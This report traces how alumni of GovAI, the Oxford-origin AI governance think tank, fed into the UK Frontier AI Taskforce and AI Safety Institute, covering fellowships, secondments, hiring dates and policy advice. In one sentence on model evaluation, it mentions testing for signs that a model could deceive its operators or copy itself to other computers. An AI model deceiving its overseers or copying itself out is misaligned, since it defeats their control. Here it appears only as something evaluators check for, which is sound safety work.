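# Oxford AI governance alumni in the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

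## The Oxford centre and the government bodies of 2023

In June 2023 the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom had research experience in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. By 2 November the government had a permanent AI Safety Institute with its own research team, and had just hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. People trained at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that developed within the University of Oxford, were involved at several points in between, some on loan to government departments and one eventually near the top of the Institute. How much of the government's speed they account for is harder to determine and depends a good deal on who is counted.

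The figure of one researcher comes from Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth named the researcher as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join DSIT that April. The count covers only DSIT's own employees working on frontier AI, and leaves out outside advisers and everyone in other departments. Hogarth also had some reason to stress the low starting point, since the same report appealed for job applicants. The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated the comparison in the spring of 2024 but dropped the word "frontier", which made Rajkumar the department's only AI researcher of any kind, a stronger claim than the original. The growth was real on either wording, since the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then.

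### GovAI and its break with the university

GovAI works on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies might steer the development and use of AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it. Accounts of its founding date differ because the organisation moved from Yale to Oxford and changed its name twice between 2016 and 2018. GovAI now dates itself to 2016, when Dafoe started a research group at Yale. In a 2021 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, it gave 2018 instead and listed two predecessors: the Yale group, called the Global Politics of AI Research Group, and an Oxford-based Governance of AI Program that began in 2017.

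From 2018 the centre belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and so was part of the university. Dafoe signed GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* as the centre's director and as an associate professor at Oxford, and would-be collaborators wrote to an email address on the university's philosophy domain.

GovAI split from Oxford in 2021, after DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, offered Dafoe a senior role. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his doing so. Its leaders chose to turn it into an independent nonprofit. They had already been considering a similar change, partly because a nonprofit would have lower administrative overheads and partly because most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

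When GovAI relaunched, it was still in the same Oxford building as FHI, where its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow, but its legal position had changed. It now operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that provides a project with a legal home and handles its money. The sponsor was initially the Centre for Effective Altruism and, by 2023, Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists separating from Effective Ventures and creating independent entities in Britain and the United States as work for the coming year. So in the year the Taskforce was hiring, "Oxford" described GovAI's origin and where its fellows spent their three months, not its legal status. A researcher at GovAI in 2019 worked at an Oxford University centre, but by 2023 the fellowship did not come with a university post. GovAI has since moved further from Oxford,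 with offices in Washington and London.

GovAI says it aims to produce research and advice for governments and AI companies, and to train people in AI governance and help place them in institutions that lack such expertise. It does the training and placement mainly through a three-month Seasonal Fellowship and a one-year visiting post called a Research Scholarship. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that was GovAI's largest funder (it has since become Coefficient Giving), described one two-year grant of $2,537,600 as supporting both research and a talent pipeline for the field.

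GovAI was small for its mission. It spent $3.9 million in 2023 and had 25 people in research and operations in May 2024. In its annual report covering 2023, GovAI told supporters that former fellows had taken full-time government jobs, including at the AI Safety Institute, but it did not name them or say how many there were.

### One government body, four names

The first of the government bodies, the Foundation Model Taskforce, was named after foundation models, which are AI systems trained on very large collections of text, images or other data and usable for many different tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are a familiar example.

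| In use | Name | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Build British capability in foundation models and spread their use; from June, safety research as a priority |
| September to November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate the risks of the most advanced models |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Test advanced models, conduct safety research, share findings |
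| Since February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Continue that work with more weight on national security and crime |

The Taskforce's original job was largely economic. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, gave it an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and public-service procurement, and the first public-service pilots were expected within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption. They also promised safe and reliable models, and Donelan called safety the greatest capability the country could develop, but they presented safety chiefly as the way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

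Eight weeks later, on 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* included safety research before the autumn summit among the Taskforce's main tasks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy written at GovAI, places this shift towards safety after a month in which the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak and endorsed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its account does not mention any advice from GovAI. This is only weak evidence that GovAI had little to do with the shift, since one would not expect an organisation to claim credit in a scholarly chapter.

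On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its stated mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate risks from the most advanced AI systems. Hogarth called it a start-up inside government. Administratively, it was part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy covered new appointees. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

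The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By that definition, a frontier model from October 2023 would be far from the frontier now. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by GovAI researchers, had helped to put the term into circulation that year. It tied the term to danger as well as capability, applying it to models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Ritchie and colleagues, who include the paper's lead author, write that the term gained currency and that the government then adopted it for the Taskforce, but they give no evidence that the paper led to the new name.

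The Taskforce's central activity was model evaluation, which means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, especially what harm it could help cause. An evaluator might check how much a model helps with a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards withstand a determined attempt to break them. Evaluators also look for signs that a model could deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers. The government took on this work because the companies ran most such tests on their own models and nobody outside could verify the results.

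Evaluation requires people who can build experiments around large models, and the Taskforce said it particularly wanted AI researchers interested in technical risk assessment. GovAI mainly trained people to do policy research. Some of its scholars had technical backgrounds, but such a programme would probably supply more of a new institute's advisers and strategists than of its engineers.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers described this as putting the Taskforce on a permanent footing. That description is fair, because Hogarth stayed as chair, the advisory board carried over, and the Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new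 staff. The Institute did not yet have a chief executive, and it had no regulatory powers. Its evaluations set no pass mark, it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, and it relied on companies' promises of access.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government assigned the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations to the Institute and left its other work with policy teams in DSIT. That other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability, had been the justification for the Taskforce in April.

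The government also changed how it described the £100 million. In April the money was for infrastructure and procurement. By November ministers were citing the same sum as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. The figure therefore probably overstates what the safety team had to spend in 2023. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding annually until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute now says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

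The body last changed its name under a Labour government. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office.

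The Institute's own website still places it within DSIT, while the official GOV.UK page for the AI Security Institute places it in the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in July 2026. Lord Vallance chairs this taskforce, which is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a role for Leung, a GovAI alumna, in both the Institute and the new taskforce.

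### Alumni, academics and co-authors

Several people around the Taskforce and the Institute had connections to Oxford or to a GovAI paper. These connections were of three quite different kinds, but together they can give the impression that GovAI staffed both bodies.

In this report, GovAI alumni are people who have held a fellowship, scholarship or staff post at the organisation, including those still there. One of them, Ben Clifford, had founded a start-up and run sales teams before becoming a Research Scholar. While at GovAI, he worked with the British government on the Bletchley summit and the Institute. GovAI had selected him and given him a year's post, so it can reasonably claim some part in what he went on to do.

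Other Oxford academics joined by routes other than GovAI. Yarin Gal ran the university's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and kept his associate professorship when the Taskforce recruited him as research director, its most senior research post. His appointment reflects Oxford's strength in machine learning. The only basis for counting it as a GovAI placement is that he and the think tank were in the same city.

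Some people only wrote papers with GovAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from a wide range of institutions, including Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. She later joined the Taskforce from that nonprofit to work on testing the social effects of AI. Co-authorship is a poor guide to who trained whom, and it can also come after government work. Rajkumar, DSIT's lone researcher in June 2023, co-wrote a January 2025 paper included in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the time the paper came out, he had been in and around government AI policy for well over a year.

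The lines between FHI and GovAI, and between staff and collaborators, are not always clear. Garfinkel held posts at both organisations at once, and GovAI's core research team has included academics whom it did not formally employ. When it relaunched, GovAI also listed 18 "affiliates", who included both former staff and outside collaborators. Affiliation alone therefore does not show that someone held a post, and each case needs separate evidence of one.

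Siddarth worked with the Taskforce on secondment, an arrangement in which an employee works for another body for a fixed period and normally keeps their original job. This lets a department bring in an expert quickly, without first creating a permanent post. GovAI reported that it also supported DSIT through secondments in 2023, as well as through memos and advice. Its annual report does not give the secondees' names or number, how long they stayed, or what work they did.

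## How fellowships and research posts trained people for policy work

GovAI's main training scheme, the three-month Seasonal Fellowship, took 12 people in 2022, the year before the government set up the Taskforce, and 81 in 2025. Most of what GovAI has published about how the scheme works describes the later, larger cohorts, but the basic design seems to have changed little. Newcomers to AI governance each do a supervised research project and spend the rest of their time learning about the field and meeting people who work in it.

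### The three months of a fellowship

The fullest description is in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, the call for a cohort that will work in London from January to April 2027. Applicants can be at the start of their careers or well established in a neighbouring field. GovAI sets no degree requirement, but it expects most of the promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or policy work in subjects such as computer science, economics, biosecurity and China studies. It looks for clear writing, strong reasoning, relevant knowledge, good judgement about which research questions are worth pursuing, and a serious interest in an AI governance career. The last criterion is sensible for a training scheme, but it complicates claims about the fellowship's results because GovAI picks people who already mean to enter the field.

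GovAI selects fellows in three rounds. Candidates first send a written application, and GovAI asks some of them to take an automated test of abstract reasoning that lasts about 20 minutes. The second round is a paid, remote work test, and the third is an interview and reference checks. The call for GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* described the same rounds without the automated test, which GovAI probably added to cope with the volume of applications. Candidates for summer 2027 had to apply by 22 November 2026, nine months before the fellowship ends on 27 August 2027.

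When the fellows arrive, GovAI pairs each with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. They do not need a finished proposal. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then choose a project with the supervisor's advice, which leaves about ten weeks to research and write it up. A research manager, who coaches several fellows at once, helps them decide what to produce and for which readers. The final product can be a journal article or a white paper, but GovAI equally accepts a blog post or a newspaper opinion piece if that would reach the right people.

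Alongside the project, fellows have weekly seminars, question sessions with specialists and skills workshops. They also comment on each other's drafts at work-in-progress meetings. GovAI encourages them to talk to its staff and contacts about what job to look for next. For winter 2027, it pays fellows £12,000 for the three months, helps with the cost of travel to London, and provides a desk and weekday lunches. It can also sponsor visas.

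A fellow's project may have little to do with the daily work of a government department. Calvin Duff, for example, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office before taking a GovAI winter fellowship. According to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), he used it to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He has since taken a second fellowship, at IAPS. Duff presumably had little to learn from GovAI about how government works, but the fellowship could give him time to study AI and introduce him to specialists in it.

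Much of this structure was in place by 2023. GovAI credits Emma Bluemke, who ran its research management for about two years. She started with a cohort of four people and very little organisation, and added the question sessions, the career-planning advice and opportunities for hands-on policy work. That cohort, which GovAI does not date, was not the first. GovAI had launched a fellowship in the summer of 2019, while still part of the university, with five fellows chosen from more than 250 applicants. The fellows in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) came from various disciplines. Some worked on subjects entirely new to them, while others extended research they had already begun, so the amount of new training must have varied a good deal.

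### A year as a Research Scholar

The Research Scholar post lasts a year and is much less structured. Scholars can do policy, social science or technical research, advise policymakers, or start their own project. GovAI hosted 13 scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

Many already had substantial careers. Of the nine scholars in post in May 2024, Claire Dennis had been an American diplomat, Leonie Koessler had worked for the German government, and Oliver Ritchie had advised British ministers at the Treasury on subjects including tax reform and the response to COVID-19. Alan Chan was finishing a doctorate in machine learning. For people like these, the year was a chance to learn about AI or policy, whichever they knew less about.

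Some scholars also get direct experience of government. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that the organisation was supporting secondments for scholars more often and had lent more of its people to outside bodies, including DSIT and the OECD. Some of its team were also lent to the Institute that year.

People also moved from government to GovAI. According to his GovAI profile, John Lidiard was a senior policy adviser in the British government, where he supported the Institute's evaluations of how people might misuse AI models, before he joined GovAI in 2025. Anyone who counted the people with both GovAI and the Institute on their CVs would wrongly credit GovAI with training him for that earlier job.

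The early scholars did not go mainly to the British government. GovAI picked out three successes from its first cohort in 2024. One was leading a team at Demos, a British think tank, another was running a major workstream at RAND, an American research organisation, and the third had founded a body that arranges talks between American and Chinese researchers. GovAI did report a scholar's move to the Institute in 2025, along with moves to Microsoft and to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another British think tank.

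### Lennart Heim's two years

When Lennart Heim left GovAI for RAND, GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training programme. He had arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, stayed on as a Research Scholar, and then won a post as a staff researcher. By GovAI's account, he became a leading figure in the field in two years.

Heim's subject was compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a lever for AI policy. Chips are physical objects that a government can detect and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track. Only a very small number of companies can make advanced chips. These features give governments a practical way to see who is building large AI systems and, if they choose, to deny someone the means to do it. The main report on the subject, which Heim co-wrote, acknowledges that the same features make the approach risky,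 since careless rules could damage privacy or concentrate power.

Heim and Janet Egan proposed a "know your customer" scheme for companies that rent out computing power. Banks already have to check who their customers are, and under the scheme cloud providers would do the same for anyone renting enough computing power to build a frontier model. GovAI reported in 2024 that the American government was exploring similar measures. GovAI listed just over 60 publications and other outputs between January 2023 and March 2024, and Heim's name is on at least a dozen of them, including responses to American government consultations and an article about what the British summit should try to achieve. GovAI says that policymakers regularly asked for his advice and that he advised both the American and British governments. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed him as a researcher at RAND, a professor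 at its graduate school and still an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

Heim's career is good evidence that a newcomer could become a government adviser very quickly. It is weaker evidence for the value of the fellowship, which took up only three months of those two years. He spent most of the two years at GovAI as a scholar or member of staff, working on a subject that governments happened to be taking up at the time. GovAI also chose him as an example because he did so well. He advised the British government from outside and then left for an American organisation, so DSIT did not gain a member of staff.

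### Research jobs and doctorates before 2021

While GovAI belonged to FHI, it trained people mainly by employing them as researchers or taking them on as doctoral students. The group was small, with seven core researchers in 2019 and, GovAI reported, nine in 2020. Its wider circle of affiliates and collaborators grew from 16 to 21. Toby Shevlane joined as a researcher in 2019, and Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot became doctoral scholars.

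Junior people in this group often learned by writing papers with senior ones. Shevlane and GovAI's founder, Dafoe, wrote about whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse the technology more than it helps people trying to defend against them. Dafoe also wrote about export controls in AI with Jade Leung and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer. Leung completed the centre's first doctorate in 2019. Her thesis examined how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography changed as each matured, and what that might suggest about who would end up controlling AI.

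A doctorate was a much longer training than a fellowship, and those who completed one had time to build careers before the government started hiring. By 2023 Shevlane was the lead author of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on the kind of testing that the Taskforce took up that summer. Leung, the alumna who later rose highest in the Institute, also did a doctorate. GovAI says that she helped to found and lead the organisation, so it would be a little misleading to call her a product of its training. These few early researchers are a more plausible source of senior staff in 2023 than the much larger number of people who have held fellowships since.

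### Numbers, cost and dates

| Year | Seasonal Fellows | Applications | Research Scholars | GovAI's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | over 250 | – | – |
| 2022 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 13 (to spring 2024) | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 14 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 15 | $11.9 million |
| 2026 (planned) | about 100 | – | 18–20 | – |

A dash means GovAI's reports for those years give no figure. Some scholars are counted in two years because a one-year post usually spans two calendar years. GovAI planned to take 37 fellows in 2024 and took 36. It gives two totals for 2025, 74 fellows in its director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The higher total is probably right because it matches the 125 per cent growth GovAI reports for that year.

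Applications to GovAI's fellowship grew far faster than places, from about 28 per place in 2023 to about 270 in 2024. Some of that increase must reflect the general surge of interest in AI, but it let GovAI be extremely selective, so its later alumni were probably very able regardless of what the fellowship did for them.

GovAI does not publish a separate cost for its training schemes, and the spending in the table also covers research, policy advice and administration. The summer 2025 stipend was £11,000. If the other cohorts that year received similar amounts, stipends for the year's 81 fellows came to roughly £890,000, around a tenth of GovAI's 2025 spending. This estimate excludes supervisor and staff time and office costs.

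The dates of GovAI's fellowships reveal more about its contribution to the Taskforce than the total number of fellows does. The Taskforce recruited its first researchers in the summer of 2023, while that summer's GovAI fellows were in Oxford working on their projects. Applications for their fellowship had closed on 15 January, three months before the Taskforce existed, and they could have moved into government in the autumn at the earliest. The 36 fellows of 2024 started after the Institute had replaced the Taskforce.

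That leaves a small pool for the summer hiring, made up of the 12 fellows of 2022, those of the 24 fellows of 2023 who came in the winter group, the handful from earlier years, and the scholars and researchers. Some of them had already taken jobs elsewhere. GovAI hosted 158 fellows in the five years for which it has published numbers, and about three quarters of them started in 2024 or 2025, so the programme grew to its present size after the government's rush to hire. GovAI gave the rising demand for AI governance specialists in 2023 as a reason to keep investing in training.

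This is all consistent with GovAI's statement that former fellows had joined the Institute, since people from the 2022 and 2023 cohorts had time to join after the November launch. But the statement supports a claim about the Institute's growth and is very little evidence about the Taskforce's first hires.

### What happened to the fellows afterwards

GovAI's early evidence on results consisted of surveys that fellows filled in at the end of their three months. In 2024 GovAI reported, without giving figures, that fellows overwhelmingly found the programme valuable, especially for building expertise and making contacts. People who have just finished a paid fellowship, and may want a reference from it, are likely to rate it generously.

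In 2024 GovAI carried out its first comprehensive survey of alumni. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. GovAI did not publish the number of respondents or the response rate. A larger problem is that respondents had to compare their actual careers with careers they never had, which nobody can do reliably. It is also unclear what a 50 per cent increase in impact would mean.

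The estimate of one year, taken at face value, suggests that many fellows would have reached the same point without GovAI, only later. Having a suitable person available a year early would ordinarily be a modest benefit, but it could have mattered a great deal in 2023, when the government was trying to assemble a team in months. This applies only to people who had finished their training by then, and there were few of them.

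GovAI has more recently reported that about 60 per cent of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or different fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. This is a better measure than a satisfaction survey because it tracks the jobs people hold. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers and plans to use it to improve its selection and career support.

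The main outside evidence is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 118 from GovAI. Clay found them through LinkedIn, so the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship there, which Clay estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. Coverage of GovAI looks better, since 118 is about three quarters of the 158 fellows in GovAI's published totals, although some of the 118 may have attended in years those totals don't cover.

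Clay's preliminary analysis found that around 80 per cent of alumni across the nine programmes still work in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits. Clay worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide what counted as AI safety work, and advises readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. It may well be too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to keep an old fellowship on their profile. One reader pointed out that MATS, a large programme for technical researchers, reports 446 alumni where Clay found 218. Clay gives no separate figure for GovAI, and the 80 per cent figure does not conflict with GovAI's 60 per cent, which counts a narrower set of jobs.

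The dataset is more reliable on people who took several fellowships. Of the 118 people from GovAI, 24 had done at least one of the other fellowships. Fifteen did so before GovAI and 12 afterwards, with three people in both groups. GovAI's closest connection was to ERA, another AI safety fellowship, with 13 links. This overlap makes it hard to decide which programme deserves credit for a career. On ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page, Claire Dennis describes the ERA fellowship as a turning point. She was later a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA and GovAI can both fairly count her as a success, so adding up the alumni each programme claims would count her twice.

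None of these sources has a comparison group. GovAI chooses able people who already want to work in AI governance, so one would expect most of them to end up doing so. Clay calls the question of how many would have done so without GovAI the "golden egg" of the subject, and admits to having no method for answering it. GovAI is in a better position to answer it, because it tests and interviews many more people than it accepts. It could follow the candidates who narrowly missed a place and compare their careers with those of the fellows. Until someone does that, the available figures show that GovAI's alumni often stay in the field, but not how much GovAI contributed to this.

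### The applied track and the Institute's own projects

GovAI moved to London in April 2025, partly to be nearer to policymakers, and began a separate fellowship in Washington that October. The London fellowship now has two tracks, the research track described above and an applied track for people who want to work in AI governance without doing research as their main job. GovAI introduced the applied track in summer 2026 because organisations in the field were short of managers, communications staff and people who could deal with policymakers.

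GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* first advertised a format much like that of the research track. Fellows would choose their own projects, spend two weeks settling on a plan with a mentor, and carry it out over the other ten. GovAI changed this almost immediately. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows now work on projects that GovAI or its partner organisations propose, and the partners that submitted projects for summer 2026 included the AI Security Institute. GovAI does not say what the Institute proposed. Its general examples of applied work include running a series of events, designing a training programme for policymakers, writing memos on policies under discussion, and automating an organisation's internal tasks.

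The arrangement gives the Institute a role in GovAI's training that no source describes it or the Taskforce having in 2023. The Institute can propose a project, and a fellow may spend three months on it at GovAI's office without the Institute having to create a post. The Institute also sees how a potential recruit works, and the fellow learns what the Institute needs before applying for a job there. GovAI has not yet published figures on where the first applied fellows went when they finished in August 2026.

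## Secondments and advice to Whitehall before 2023

In spring 2022 Markus Anderljung, previously GovAI's deputy director, went on secondment to the Cabinet Office. He and Jonas Schuett, a German-trained lawyer who joined GovAI afterwards, each spent a few months in its Brexit Opportunities Unit, working on how Britain should regulate AI. This is the best-documented contact between GovAI and the British government before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which AI became a higher priority for ministers.

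### The Cabinet Office secondment

A Brexit unit had reason to be interested in AI because Boris Johnson's government wanted lighter technology rules than the European Union's. When the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out its plans for AI regulation in July 2022, it linked them to a wider programme of regulatory reform after Brexit. Markus Anderljung's title was Senior AI Policy Specialist, and he advised on the UK's regulatory approach to AI, according to his GovAI profile.

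There is no public record of who proposed the loan or who paid Anderljung's salary, and accounts of its length differ. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours said on its podcast in 2023 that he had been at the Cabinet Office for "much of 2022", but he wrote in 2022 that he was there for a few months that spring. His account is probably more accurate, because he gave it soon afterwards and was signing documents as GovAI's head of policy by 5 August.

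Anderljung also wrote in 2022 that he and Schuett had contributed to the work behind the July policy paper. That is good evidence that they took part, but it doesn't show which of their ideas, if any, the government adopted. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the paper proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles with a light touch, concentrate on high-risk concerns over "hypothetical or low risks", and regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Anderljung is the second author of their history, which does not credit him or GovAI with any part in the paper.

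The paper's approach differed considerably from Anderljung's public recommendations. Within weeks he was arguing that the obligations on AI developers should grow with the capability of their systems, whatever people used them for. If he had made that case inside the Cabinet Office, he had evidently failed to persuade the government. The government promised to explore whether it needed new institutions to oversee the whole system and anticipate future problems, which was closer to GovAI's interests. But ministers had already said in 2021 that they would consider more regulation across sectors, so one can't infer much from this promise either.

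Christopher Thomas also contributed to the 2022 paper and to the 2021 national AI strategy, according to his LSE profile. He had worked at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the responsible use of AI.

### Movement in the other direction

GovAI does not seem to have supplied Schuett to the government. The OECD's profile, *Jonas Schuett*, lists him as Expert Advisor (Artificial Intelligence) at the Cabinet Office before he joined GovAI, and GovAI's *Jonas Schuett* gives the same order of events. Anderljung described both himself and Schuett as on loan, so another organisation may have lent Schuett, though it is unclear which. GovAI seems to have lent the government only one of them, though both had Cabinet Office experience when they later worked at GovAI.

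Oliver Ritchie, the former Treasury adviser, also moved from government to GovAI, but later. He held a one-year post as a Research Scholar in May 2024, so he presumably arrived after the spring of 2023. He would have brought knowledge of how ministers make decisions, but there is no sign that advice on AI reached the government through him while he was an official.

On 1 August 2022, *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022) introduced a group that would work out what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. Two of its three members had just worked in the Cabinet Office. Anderljung led the team, Schuett specialised in corporate governance and Lennart Heim in computing power.

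The team's first topics included whether regulation should target foundation models, and how to help regulators gain expertise and adapt faster. The second question was a natural one for someone who had just spent months working on a system that relied on existing regulators, but GovAI did not present the team as a result of the secondment. It had been planning more policy work since 2021, when it left Oxford and found it easier to hire. The team's work was intended for the American, British and EU governments and for AI companies, and Anderljung ran the team from the San Francisco Bay Area. He expected other organisations to do most of the lobbying.

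In *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, an interview he gave after the secondment, Anderljung said that people differ widely on when human-level AI might arrive, so a proposal that makes sense only if it comes within about 20 years will struggle to win support. He preferred to start from an existing problem and solve it in a way that also prepared for more powerful systems. This would have been sensible advice for anyone trying to interest the Brexit Opportunities Unit in catastrophic risk, but he was talking partly about how to influence AI companies and did not say that he had learned it in government.

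### Written advice on computing power

GovAI also responded to three official consultations between May and August 2022, two American and one British. The British one was for the Future of Compute Review, a joint Treasury and DCMS inquiry into the country's need for large-scale computing, as The Stack's *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"* reported.

In *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) argued that the government should treat computing power as a rough measure of how much care an AI system needs. Systems trained with more computing power tend to perform better, and more capable systems can do more harm through misuse or accident. A government can ask for a figure for the computing power used in training, but there was no agreed way to measure the quality of data, which also matters.

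They also showed that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 55 million-fold in 12 years. The world's fastest supercomputer had improved only about 245-fold over a similar period. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more to buy or rent chips and run them for longer. Universities could not keep up, and private laboratories had set every record for training computation since 2016.

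Heim and Anderljung made five recommendations. One was that the government should think broadly about how to support academic AI research, since some researchers might benefit more from funding than from computers. Another was that it should encourage "structured access", in which people use a model over the internet without getting a copy of it, so the provider can monitor their use and block dangerous requests. To show why this might matter, the submission cited scientists who had reversed a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and found several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

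They also wanted researchers outside the companies to be able to examine powerful models, and wanted Britain to work with its allies to secure the supply of chips. Their most distinctive proposal was that any government fund providing researchers with computing power should offer access in tiers, with stricter risk reviews for projects that wanted more.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) also submitted evidence, in *Future of compute review*. They came from Cambridge University, the AI company Anthropic and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank concerned with extreme risks. The Cambridge contributors included a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. The group organised its evidence around the goals of the 2021 AI strategy and, like GovAI, recommended tiered access.

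The Review does not seem to have adopted the idea. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained that the Review lacked an adequate plan for responsible use of computing power. Heim and Anderljung signed the response in a personal capacity, alongside people from CLTR, CSER and OpenAI. The signatories again asked for tiered access, and the text published by GovAI (2023) refers readers to the earlier submissions from GovAI and CLTR. The response also suggested that companies should have to report training runs above a certain size, and might eventually need a licence for them.

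The clearest item in the documents is a recommendation that GovAI made twice because the government had not accepted it the first time. If ministers had accepted it, it would be hard to credit GovAI, because they would have heard it from at least two groups.

### Where the 2021 strategy's interest in long-term risk came from

The government had already shown an interest in long-term AI risk. In its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, it undertook to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work whose goals are not those its makers intended. The Office for AI, a government policy unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments and look at how much technical expertise the government had.

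These commitments were a small part of the strategy. Ritchie and colleagues say they appear in a section at the end, and that the strategy's regulatory concerns were mainly bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry and to a roadmap from the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers. Two weeks before publication, according to its minutes, the AI Council (2021) discussed three pillars: investment in AI, its spread through the economy, and regulation that favoured innovation. These official origins explain the strategy's economic aims, but are a less obvious source for its passage about non-aligned AI.

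CLTR is the organisation most often suggested as an influence on the strategy. Earlier in 2021 its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had published the report *Future Proof* with Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. Mercer had been a policy adviser in a Secretary of State's office, Dannreuther had been a consultant in the Cabinet Office, and Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office. Admirers of CLTR have since credited the report with influence at the highest levels and cited the strategy as an example. The timing fits, but these admirers approved of the result and had no record of the drafting to support their claim.

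Jess Whittlestone, lead author on the compute submissions, may have been another route. She worked on AI policy at Cambridge before joining CLTR in 2022, and a CLTR notice reproduced on Longterm Wiki lists the Office for AI among the bodies she had advised by then. The same notice says the think tank's two-person founding team would grow to six by that summer, so in 2021 CLTR was even smaller than GovAI.

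CSER had been advising Parliament and government for longer. In 2018 a House of Lords committee endorsed its evidence on cybersecurity, on technology with both civilian and military uses, and on a possible AI arms race, but did not recognise a risk from superintelligence. CSER researchers also sent evidence on the National Resilience Strategy, which the AI strategy named as a place to review the government's approach to emerging technologies. According to his profile at Cambridge's CSaP, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding director, has advised the government "up to Ministerial level" on risks from AI. The profile does not date the advice, so it may have come after the AI strategy.

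Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the strategy in a joint statement. They praised its attention to longer-term challenges, asked for funding to support its commitments, and offered their institutions' help. They did not claim to have shaped it, but this is weak evidence about whether they did, because advisers are often discreet about their influence.

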